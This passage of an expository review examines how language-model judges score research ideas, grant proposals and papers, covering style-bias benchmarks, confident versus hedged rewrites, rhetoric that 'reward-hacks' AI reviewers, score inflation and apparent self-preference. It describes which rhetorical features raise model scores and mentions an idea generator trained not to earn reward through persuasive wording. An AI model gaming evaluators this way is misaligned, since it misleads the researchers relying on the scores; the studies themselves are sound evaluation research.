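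Some important papers attract few citations at first. *MIRAI* (2026), a study of predicting and generating influential research, describes an alternative measure called time-rescaled PageRank. PageRank gives more weight to citations from influential papers, and the rescaling adjusts for a paper's age. According to *MIRAI*, this measure captures long-term influence better than raw citation counts do.

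A better count still wouldn't show how much a laboratory gains by pursuing an idea. A paper that appears within four months of a forecast usually reports work that was already under way. Predicting such a paper shows that a model understands the field, but a laboratory that follows the prediction may only repeat what others are about to publish. An idea that nobody else would have tried could be worth more, but it would score zero on a time-split test.

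Citation records also leave out most failures, because ideas that don't work seldom become papers. At best, a judge trained on them learns one part of promise, which is how valuable an idea would be if it succeeded. Idea B in the opening example, worth 40 if it succeeded, had an expected net gain of 1.875 with a small first test. If its chance of success were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the gain would be 0.005 × (40 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.0975, which is less than the 0.3 for the safe idea A. A judge that had learned only the value of success would rank B far above A in both cases.

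## Polish: what happens to the scores when only the wording changes

When leading models voted on generated ideas in the study by Tong and colleagues, one favoured an idea partly because it was "better-branded". It may also have been the better idea, so the vote doesn't prove that wording affects scores. The same problem applies to every comparison between texts that differ in both content and style.

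### Novelty claims in 99,245 abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall (2026) made a very large comparison of this kind in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, using journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models had scored the articles from 1 to 4 based only on their titles and abstracts. A small language model picked out 810 of 30,303 common three-word phrases that might signal a claim of novelty, and both researchers accepted 282 of them, such as "a novel approach". At least one of the accepted phrases appeared in 17.5% of the abstracts.

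Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.080 to 0.106 points higher on average, depending on the broad field. Most of the difference was in originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. Originality had the largest difference in 30 of 34 subject areas. A pure halo effect would have raised all three scores together, so the pattern looks more like a response to one cue.

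But researchers who have done something new tend to say so, and ChatGPT may have recognised original work. In 33 of the 34 areas, ChatGPT ranked abstracts with novelty phrases more favourably, relative to the human scores, than abstracts without them. This doesn't settle the question, because the assessment body had deleted the scores of individual articles and the human figure is the average for a whole department. An unusually original article will stand out from that average even if ChatGPT scores it correctly. Kousha and Thelwall therefore don't claim that the phrases caused the higher scores.

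Other correlations between style and scores have the same weakness. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), ChatGPT's scores rose with the linguistic complexity of abstracts, while departments' average expert scores correlated positively and significantly with it in only 9 of 34 areas. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of conference papers with human ratings on a ten-point scale. The gap between model and human ratings was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for papers with long titles than for those with short ones, after adjustment for many other features. But a longer title can also tell the reader more about the work.

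### Fifteen versions of one idea

If two versions of a text describe the same idea in different words, any consistent difference between their scores must come from the wording. To test this, the rewrite has to leave the content alone, and the analysis has to allow for random variation, because a model may give the same text a different score each time it scores it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, applied this method to research ideas. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 ideas from conference papers in computer science, biology, economics and other fields. Each idea has 15 versions, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 except for the unchanged original:

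| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference | The original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric |
| Style changed | Verbose, grand, overconfident, focused on novelty, focused on applications |
| Substance changed | Hollow (support removed, persuasive wording kept), flawed (logical weaknesses added), enriched (substantive information added) |
| Mixed | A hollow idea with grand novelty claims, a flawed idea in confident language, an enriched idea in verbose language, and a version that combines grand, novelty and application claims |

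The judges scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings: with no other literature, with a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, and with the 50 papers most relevant to the original idea. They saw only the papers' titles and abstracts.

Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures. The first, which they call the Style Bias Index, is the average size of the change in score when only the style changes:

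style shift = average of |score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|

Their published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both terms, but this cancels out. The other two measures are shares of pairs:

substance recognition = pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher / all such pairs

substance over packaging = pairs in which a good plain version outscores a weak persuasive one / all such pairs

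The pairs for substance recognition are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. Suppose a judge gives one idea these scores for rigour:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 6 |
| Verbose | 7 |
| Overconfident | 5 |
| Enriched | 7 |
| Hollow | 6 |
| Flawed | 4 |
| Hollow with grand novelty claims | 7 |
| Flawed in confident language | 5 |

The style shift averages the sizes of the score changes for the verbose and overconfident versions, so it is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 even though one score rose and the other fell. Substance recognition is 2/3, because the tie between the plain and hollow versions counts as a failure. Substance over packaging is 1/2, because the plain version scores higher than the confident flawed one but lower than the grand hollow one.

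### Results for direct judging

Four general models, judging directly, averaged 0.566 on style shift, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on substance over packaging. The last two scores may reflect more than guessing, even though they are close to 0.5. Tied pairs earn no credit, so a judge that guessed would score below 0.5 if it tied on some pairs. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and ordered 84% of the rest correctly would score 0.504.

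The averages also hide large differences between the models. These are each model's means over the three settings:

| Judge | Style shift | Substance recognition | Substance over packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Without Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the averages would be 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70. Three of the four judges are small open models, so the headline figures are a poor guide to the judges a well-funded laboratory would use.

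Clarity scores moved most (1.185), followed by feasibility (0.702). If these figures come from the same scores as the 0.566 average, the other three qualities moved by only about 0.31 on average. Clarity is partly a quality of the writing, so a judge should change that score when the writing changes. The change in feasibility scores is harder to defend, because grander language doesn't change what equipment or skills a project needs. Some of it may be reasonable for the verbose versions, since their extra detail could make a plan look easier to follow.

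Random variation could account for much of the style shift, because the measure ignores direction. If a judge has no preference for any style but its scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, two readings will differ by 2 × 0.5 / √π = 0.56 points on average. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed the same papers ten times each on a ten-point scale, and the scores of four models had standard deviations of about 0.5. A style shift of 0.566 may therefore reflect a real preference for certain styles, unstable scoring, or both.

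Unstable scores also matter to a laboratory because they can change which ideas it selects. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas once in plain wording and again in each of the other styles. The share of top-ranked ideas that changed rose from 4.6% for the top 5 to 15.9%, or about five ideas, for the top 30. Every idea within a ranking had the same style, so a bonus that a judge gave equally to all grand-sounding ideas would not have changed the ranking. Real pools mix promotional and plain language, so style could affect the selection more.

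### Retrieval, warnings and a style detector

A judge that gives every idea the same score has a style shift of zero, but it also gets zero on the other two measures, because every pair is a tie. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this when given the fixed set of literature. Its style shift was only 0.078, but it never scored the better version higher in either kind of pair.

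Retrieval appears to have had a milder version of this effect. The four general judges' average style shift was 0.73 without any literature and 0.32 with the 50 most relevant papers, but substance recognition also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The change was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose style shift fell from 0.49 to 0.20 and whose substance recognition fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The literature may have made its scores more uniform without making its judgments more accurate.

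Ji and colleagues also tried three ways of making the judges aware of style:

| Method | Style shift | Substance recognition | Substance over packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes on style from a general model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes on style from a trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

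The prompt had little effect on average because it shifted different judges in opposite directions. Without literature, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's substance recognition from 0.51 to 0.76 and lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.76 to 0.48.

The trained detector is a separate small model. It reads an idea, names its style, estimates how far that style is from neutral, and writes an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward elaboration. The judge receives these notes with the idea. In training, the detector learned to write notes that led a judge to give the same scores as it would with ideal notes.

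The detector mainly helped the judges recognize substance. The average style shift fell only because it fell for the two smallest judges. It rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.5-27B's substance recognition also nearly doubled, from 0.46 to 0.88, so the detector may have led it to use a wider range of scores.

The high figure for substance over packaging is weaker evidence than it looks, because the persuasive version in those pairs is always the worse one. A judge could get every pair right just by marking down persuasive language. Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have done this with notes from the general model, since they got every pair right but their style shifts rose to 1.28 and 1.08. A laboratory using a judge that marks down persuasive language would reject good ideas because their authors wrote enthusiastically. The detector may also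 have learned to recognise how DeepSeek-V3 writes hollow and flawed ideas, which would help less with ideas from other writers.

### Whether the content stayed the same

Two people checked whether the rewrites had preserved the ideas, using 40 pairs for each kind of rewrite. For the most promotional kind, which combined grand claims with claims about novelty and applications, they found the substance unchanged in 87.5% of pairs and the perceived quality unchanged in 82.5%. The figures for simple paraphrases were 97.5% and 95.0%. Some of the score changes may therefore have been correct.

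Changes in quality can't explain the whole style shift, though. Even if 17.5% of the restyled ideas had changed in quality and the judges had reacted only to those, their scores would have had to move by an average of about 3.2 points (0.566 / 0.175). The promotional wording may also have influenced the checkers, in which case fewer ideas had really changed.

A more basic problem is that overconfident rewrites change the claim itself. "The method will help small models" is a stronger claim than "the method may help small models" and needs more evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* treats a claim that goes beyond its evidence as a change of substance, and creates examples in which length and register stay the same. By that standard, a judge should lower an overconfident version's rigour score. But the style shift counts a lower score as a fault, just as it does a higher one.

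### Stronger models and the direction of the effect

Comparing how often each version wins solves the problem of random variation, because noise alone would favour both versions about equally. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged one, with instructions to preserve the scope and evidence of every claim. Each model reviewed one version at a time:

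| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

Three open models also favoured the confident versions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. The average difference between the two versions' scores was only 0.4 points, but the model's average score was close to the threshold, so small changes often reversed the verdict.

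Excessive hedging probably explains more of this preference than confident language does. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, the originals 1.5, and the confident versions 0.8. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident versions significantly above them. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models in the follow-up test. Adding words of certainty to the hedged versions did not reliably raise their scores. A human reader might also reasonably wonder why an author was so unsure. The risk is therefore greatest for careful writers who qualify their claims heavily.

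Close agreement with human reviewers did not prevent a model from favoring confident wording. Sonnet 4.6's scores agreed with the reviewers' more closely than any other model's did, and more closely than the reviewers agreed among themselves, yet it had the most lopsided preference for confidently worded versions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested six features of writing separately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in both directions for each feature, and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reviewed the results. These are the average changes from the original papers' overall scores, on a ten-point scale:

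| Feature | More of it | Less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on reported results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive novelty claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Broad framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominent list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why rewriting is useful. ChatGPT's scores for published articles rose with linguistic complexity, but changing the complexity here made almost no difference. The two studies used different models and texts, but perhaps the published articles with complex abstracts had other features that ChatGPT rewarded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found little effect when they rewrote papers in English typical of native or non-native writers.

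The result for novelty claims, by contrast, supports the suspicion that the phrases Kousha and Thelwall counted can raise a score by themselves, at least with some models. Claims of novelty and emphasis on results also affected scores for contribution and soundness more than scores for presentation, so the models seem to have based those scores partly on a wrong cue.

Still, the rewriters could change captions, tables and the presentation of results, though they were told to preserve the findings. A version that points out an important comparison may help a reviewer notice evidence already in the paper, so its higher soundness score isn't necessarily a mistake. The effects also varied between reviewers. GPT-5.5's scores moved less than most. Sonnet 5 scored papers about 0.3 points below the originals on average when a feature was toned down, and about 0.1 points below them even when it was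 strengthened.

A stricter prompt lowered the scores but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. It required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores for the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the score difference between assertive and cautious novelty claims grew from 0.47 to 0.61 points, and the difference for emphasis on results grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

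These two experiments used whole papers, which contain methods and results that a reviewer can check against the claims. There is less evidence on how stronger models judge short research ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues converted every idea in their novelty test into a two-part plan that stated its purpose and mechanism. Changing the format did not clearly affect the accuracy of four of the six judges. It lowered GPT-5.2's score by 6.3 points on both sets of ideas and GPT-5.4's by 8.2 points on the set that included generated ideas. Since every idea changed format at once, the test can't show whether judges would favor a well-presented idea over a plainly written one.

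### Rewriting every idea before judging

Another remedy is to remove differences in style before the judge sees the ideas. Si and colleagues put all their ideas into one style for human reviewers, and a small test suggested that this worked: experts guessing which ideas were model-written and which were human were right only 50% of the time. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach when training an idea generator to suit an individual researcher. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before a reward model scores it, so the generator can't earn a higher score through persuasive wording alone. The training also penalizes the generator if its original response invents a research gap or presents an expected result as an established one.

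Si and colleagues warn that such rewriting may change an idea's content. The checks on SciStyleBench give a rough estimate of how often this happens. When DeepSeek-V3 removed the rhetoric from 40 ideas, human checkers found the substance unchanged in 95.0% and the perceived quality unchanged in 92.5%. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting hundreds of ideas, but a laboratory should check the original text before rejecting an idea that scored just below the cutoff.

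Some differences in presentation also carry information. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which presents tools for generating ideas, puts all competing ideas into the same three sections, keeps their lengths similar and requires each to include equations. It also removes notes that mark a design choice in its own system's ideas as still open. Competing systems write no such notes, so leaving them in would impose what the paper calls an "honesty tax". Removing them makes the comparison of writing fairer, but a judge of soundness or feasibility would want to know which parts of the plan are undecided.

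## Model reviews of grant proposals and finished papers

A finished paper leaves far fewer decisions open than a plan does, and it reports what happened, so a judge no longer has to guess whether the method will work. The judge can base a soundness score on whether the results support the claims, and a contribution score on how much the results add to earlier work. Conference review forms often ask for those two scores, a presentation score and an overall rating. They leave out feasibility because the work is done. If judges confuse one quality of an idea with another only because a short text tells them too little, they should do so less often with a full paper.

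The extra text helps less than one might expect. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had open models score machine-learning papers from 1 to 10. The models rated the idea from the title, abstract and keywords, then rated the whole paper from its full text. Five models did both, and these are their average distances from the human reviewers' scores:

| Model | From the abstract | From the full text |
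|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.82 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 3.50 | 3.09 |

Four models improved slightly and one got worse. The comparison should favour the full text, because the reviewers had scored whole papers too.

Most of the error came from the models scoring papers too high. When given the full text, the nine models in the study had average scores ranging from 7.6 to 9.0. They were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that reviewers had rated 3 or lower, compared with about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher. A judge that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, so the smaller errors are weak evidence for Akella and colleagues' view that the models judge strong papers reasonably well.

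### Flat scores on a conference form

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, GPT-4o wrote complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, using the conference's guidelines. It gave nearly every paper an overall rating between 6 and 7 out of 10, and its separate scores for contribution, soundness and presentation varied nearly as little. It scored papers higher than people did at every level of quality, as judged by a held-out human review.

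The size of the inflation depended on the score. These are the average differences for the 480 papers with little sign of AI-written text:

| Score | Scale | GPT-4o minus human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1 to 10 | +1.62 |
| Contribution | 1 to 4 | +1.27 |
| Soundness | 1 to 4 | +0.96 |
| Presentation | 1 to 4 | +0.48 |

Across ICLR 2024 and 2025, human reviewers gave such papers average scores of 2.35 for contribution, 2.59 for soundness and 2.61 for presentation. Adding the differences gives GPT-4o averages of roughly 3.6, 3.5 and 3.1. Human reviewers therefore scored contribution lowest, whereas GPT-4o's lowest scores were for presentation. Because the scale ends at 4, GPT-4o also had little room to score better papers higher on contribution or soundness.

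This is clear evidence of compression, but it doesn't show whether there was a halo effect. Suppose two judges score papers on contribution and soundness, and each gives a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time on both, regardless of quality. The first judge always gives a paper the same number for both, while the second picks each score independently at random. Both judges average 3.5 on both scores at every quality level, so their graphs look the same, but the correlation between contribution and soundness is 1 for the first judge and 0 for the second. The researchers report only averages, and telling the judges apart would require data on how the two scores vary together across individual papers.

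The different amounts of inflation don't answer the question either. They show that GPT-4o didn't give every criterion the same score. But if a judge always scored presentation half a point below contribution, the two scores would also have different averages, and their correlation would be 1.

GPT-4o was not always lenient. When the researchers gave it the human reviews of 230 papers, without the papers, and asked for final decisions, it accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. GPT-4o can evidently reject a paper when people have already written down the criticisms. In the main test, it had to find the faults itself and decide how much they mattered.

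### Three scores for a grant proposal

A grant proposal has no results yet, but it usually contains more detail than a research idea. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Expert panels had scored each application from 0 to 4 for its research question, methodology and the applicant's competence. The researchers asked medium-sized open models for the same three scores and told them to judge the proposals by the standards of 1994. They ran each model five times per proposal and averaged the scores.

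Model scores had weak but mostly positive correlations with expert scores on all three qualities. The average correlation for the overall scores was 0.22. The models' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.34). Where two panels had scored the same proposal, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, though this figure comes from only 26 proposals and has a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.81. The models did about as well with a title and summary as with the full proposal, so Sandström and Thelwall regard the scores as guesses based on patterns rather than evaluations.

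The study reports no correlations between the three scores, so it does not show whether they measured three different things. It also doesn't report whether a model's methodology scores matched the experts' methodology scores better than the experts' scores for the research question. Hu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for summaries, and it would be easy to make here.

Even a strong correlation between the three scores would be hard to interpret, because the scales overlap. To score a 4, the research question must be clear and original, and the methodology must involve original material or an original technique that the applicant developed. An original proposal from an inventive applicant should therefore score well on all three even without a halo effect.

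The competence score is the most questionable of the three. The researchers had removed personal information from the proposals, so a model could rate the applicant only from the text of the plan. The rating may still have been partly right, since good researchers tend to write good plans. But a funder that treated it as separate evidence about the applicant would be counting the proposal twice.

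### Rankings inside a narrow range

Scores that are crowded together can still put papers in a useful order. Huang and Zhou (2026) distinguished crowding from poor ranking in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judge 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen so that very good and very bad papers were well represented. When the model saw only titles and abstracts, direct scoring and an Elo tournament ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human scores of 0.422 and 0.410, respectively.

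Direct scoring put 97% of papers between 6 and 8, so with a pass mark of 6 it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. The tournament rejected 66.4% of them. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. The tournament's advantage, which had come from where its scores fell on the scale, disappeared, and direct scoring agreed with the reviewers slightly more than the tournament did (0.112 compared with 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

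Moving the pass mark fixes only part of the problem. On the smaller set, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct score, so a laboratory could not have used the scores to pick the best 20. Agreement was also very low, at 0.112, compared with 0.341 between a single human reviewer and the average of the others.

Some models' rankings contain almost no information. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. They used the versions the human reviewers had read, because authors often revise a paper after criticism.

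| Reviewer | Average score out of 10 | Correlation with human scores | Accepted minus rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | | +1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.62 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 0.13 | +0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

With 50 papers, the plausible range for GPT-5's correlation is about 0.41 to 0.77, so it clearly ranked the papers better than chance. GPT-5 also gave scores that were too high. A laboratory could correct for that by raising the pass mark, but no pass mark would make the Llama scores useful. The human gap of 1.53 points isn't a fair target for the models, because the conference used the human scores to help decide which papers to accept.

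Fichtl and colleagues report only the overall scores. Their set-up would also be poor for measuring a halo effect, because each model wrote the fields of its review in order and could see its earlier answers. The researchers did this to make the reviews consistent, but it would also tend to make the separate scores more alike.

Model judges can differ greatly in severity even with the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where three models reviewed 253 papers written mainly by AI. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so they agreed moderately about which papers were better.

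In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert thought that the experiments might be unfinished, or that the paper might report only the favourable results. Gemini apparently overrated the paper's soundness and also praised its impact, which is consistent with a halo effect. But this is only one example, and a judge that is generous about everything would also praise both.

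### Good reviews with uninformative scores

Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the reviews themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5's own reviews averaged 6.7, Qwen's 5.8, and the Llama and human reviews 3.5 each. Qwen's reviews earned much higher grades than the human reviews, even though its scores for the papers had almost no relation to the human scores. A laboratory that chose a model to judge papers by how thorough its reviews looked could easily choose Qwen.

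The model reviews did contain useful criticism. GPT-5's reviews included 46% of the concerns that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential in the human reviews, and 12% of the minor ones. They also listed far more problems than the human reviews, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, GPT-5 covered about as many of the human concerns as another human reviewer would.

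Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, present a more detailed way of grading reviews. They applied it to human reviews and five automated systems on 600 papers from three conferences. Some of the names of its measures sound like qualities of a paper, but all of them describe the review:

| Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Depth of analysis | The reviewer backs up opinions with specific evidence |
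| Novelty assessment | Earlier papers support what the reviewer wrote about novelty |
| Flaw identification | The reviewer finds a large share of the known flaws |
| Prioritisation | Serious flaws come before minor ones in the review |
| Constructiveness | The comments are specific, justified, polite and easy to act on |

A review that correctly calls a paper unoriginal and names the earlier work can get full marks for novelty assessment, so the PRISM scores can't show whether a judge rates a paper's novelty separately from its soundness. They do show that a system can be good at one part of reviewing and poor at another. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, but it scored 0.363 for depth, compared with their 0.493. The list of known flaws came from the human and model reviews, so it leaves out any flaw that every review missed.

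Loc and colleagues then compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews of the two groups differed significantly on several measures, while automated reviews did so on only one measure, for one system. They conclude that the systems apply nearly the same standard to every paper, regardless of its merit, and call this their strongest evidence that models fall short of human judgment.

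That conclusion doesn't follow from these measures. An ideal reviewer would review good and bad papers in equal depth and find the same share of the flaws in both, so equal scores could be a strength. The test also had less power for the models, because their scores varied more. The human score for critical flaws differed by 0.049 between accepted and rejected papers, about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference. Several systems had scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. For them, the same difference would be only 1.9 standard errors, and it would probably not be significant after correction for testing many measures. Comparing a judge's ratings of the papers, as Fichtl and colleagues did, is the direct way to test whether it notices merit.

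### Two comparisons with citations

All these tests treat human scores as the standard. Two studies instead asked whether reviewers or models better predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper. Unlike the time-split tests of ideas, they used real papers and their own citation counts. They reached opposite conclusions:

| | Akella and colleagues | Huang and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Older papers, many of them highly cited | 126 submissions to ICLR 2025 |
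| Citation period | 5 years | 17 months |
| What the model read | Full text | Title and abstract |
| Reviewers' correlation with citations | 0.14 | 0.568 |
| Best model score, one paper at a time | 0.21 | 0.238 |
| Best model score, any method | 0.21 | 0.380 |

The models did about equally well in both studies when they scored one paper at a time. The main question is therefore why the human reviewers' correlation was 0.14 in one sample and 0.568 in the other.

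The choice of papers probably explains much of it. Akella and colleagues describe three groups in their sample: highly cited papers that reviewers had rated well, highly cited papers that reviewers had missed, and other papers that reviewers had rated well. The list omits papers that reviewers had correctly rated low, which makes the reviewers' ratings look much less predictive. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers with high ratings become highly cited, as do 30 of 100 papers with low ratings. The correlation between rating and success is 0.30. Removing the 70 papers that reviewers correctly rated low changes it to −0.37. The effect in the actual sample was presumably smaller, since the reviewers' correlation stayed positive.

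The sample also contained many famous papers. When the pass mark was low, the models identified papers in the top 1% by citations in their fields with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.52. If nearly every paper passed, as the inflated scores suggest, about 35% of the sample belonged to that top 1%. The model with the correlation of 0.21, gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025 and may have learned during training which of these papers had become famous. It was also the best of nine models. Akella and colleagues used 339 to 976 papers in a follow-up test on the same collection, and with that many papers, a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

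Huang and Zhou's sample favoured the reviewers instead. It included papers from the whole range of human scores, which makes any correlation with those scores larger. Acceptance also gives a paper publicity, so a high score can itself lead to citations. But the correlation between scores and citations was still 0.430 among accepted papers and 0.408 among rejected ones, so publicity from acceptance can't fully explain it. The reviewers also benefited from having about four people score each paper. Based on Huang and Zhou's reliability figures, a single reviewer's correlation with citations would be roughly 0.50, which is still higher than that of every model method.

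The best of those methods was *group rating*, in which the model reads five randomly chosen papers together and scores them all. Huang and Zhou checked whether each method added anything to the reviewers' scores:

| Method | Correlation with citations | After allowing for reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Elo tournament | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Direct scoring | 0.238 | 0.090 |

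The last column is a *partial correlation*, which measures the relation that remains between two quantities after subtracting what a third one predicts about both. Group ratings had a correlation of only 0.242 with the reviewers' scores, so the calculation is:

(0.380 − 0.242 × 0.568) / √((1 − 0.242²) × (1 − 0.568²)) = 0.304

The reviewers' scores alone explain about 32% of the variation in citation ranks, and adding the group ratings raises this to about 39%. The tournament and direct scores added nothing that Huang and Zhou could distinguish from chance. The group-rating result remained significant after they corrected for testing many combinations, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.13 to 0.46, because the sample was 126 papers.

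A modest gain in predicting citations could be useful, since group rating costs very little. But the model saw only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't have checked the methods or most of the results. It may have recognised popular topics instead, as Tong and colleagues' citation judge probably did to some extent, although Huang and Zhou didn't test this.

Akella and colleagues also compared scores with a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the research it built on. Disruption had a correlation of −0.09 with reviewers' scores and −0.21 with gpt-oss-120b's. The model that best predicted citations therefore also most strongly favoured work that extends existing research. A laboratory that used it to look for unusual ideas with large possible gains would probably find fewer of them.

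### Favouring model-written work

A system that both writes and ranks ideas would have a serious problem if the model judging them preferred its own work, though Bansal and colleagues found no such preference in their forecasts of experiments. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 gave its own reviews the highest grades, but it also gave high grades to Qwen's, so it may just have graded long, detailed reviews higher.

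A model that scores papers within a narrow range can also appear to favour AI-written text. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, GPT-4o's ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for papers with signs of AI-written text and by 1.62 points for other papers. The difference between the two groups disappeared among accepted papers. Papers with signs of AI-written text were more often weak, and a judge that gives nearly every paper a 6 or 7 overrates weak papers the most.
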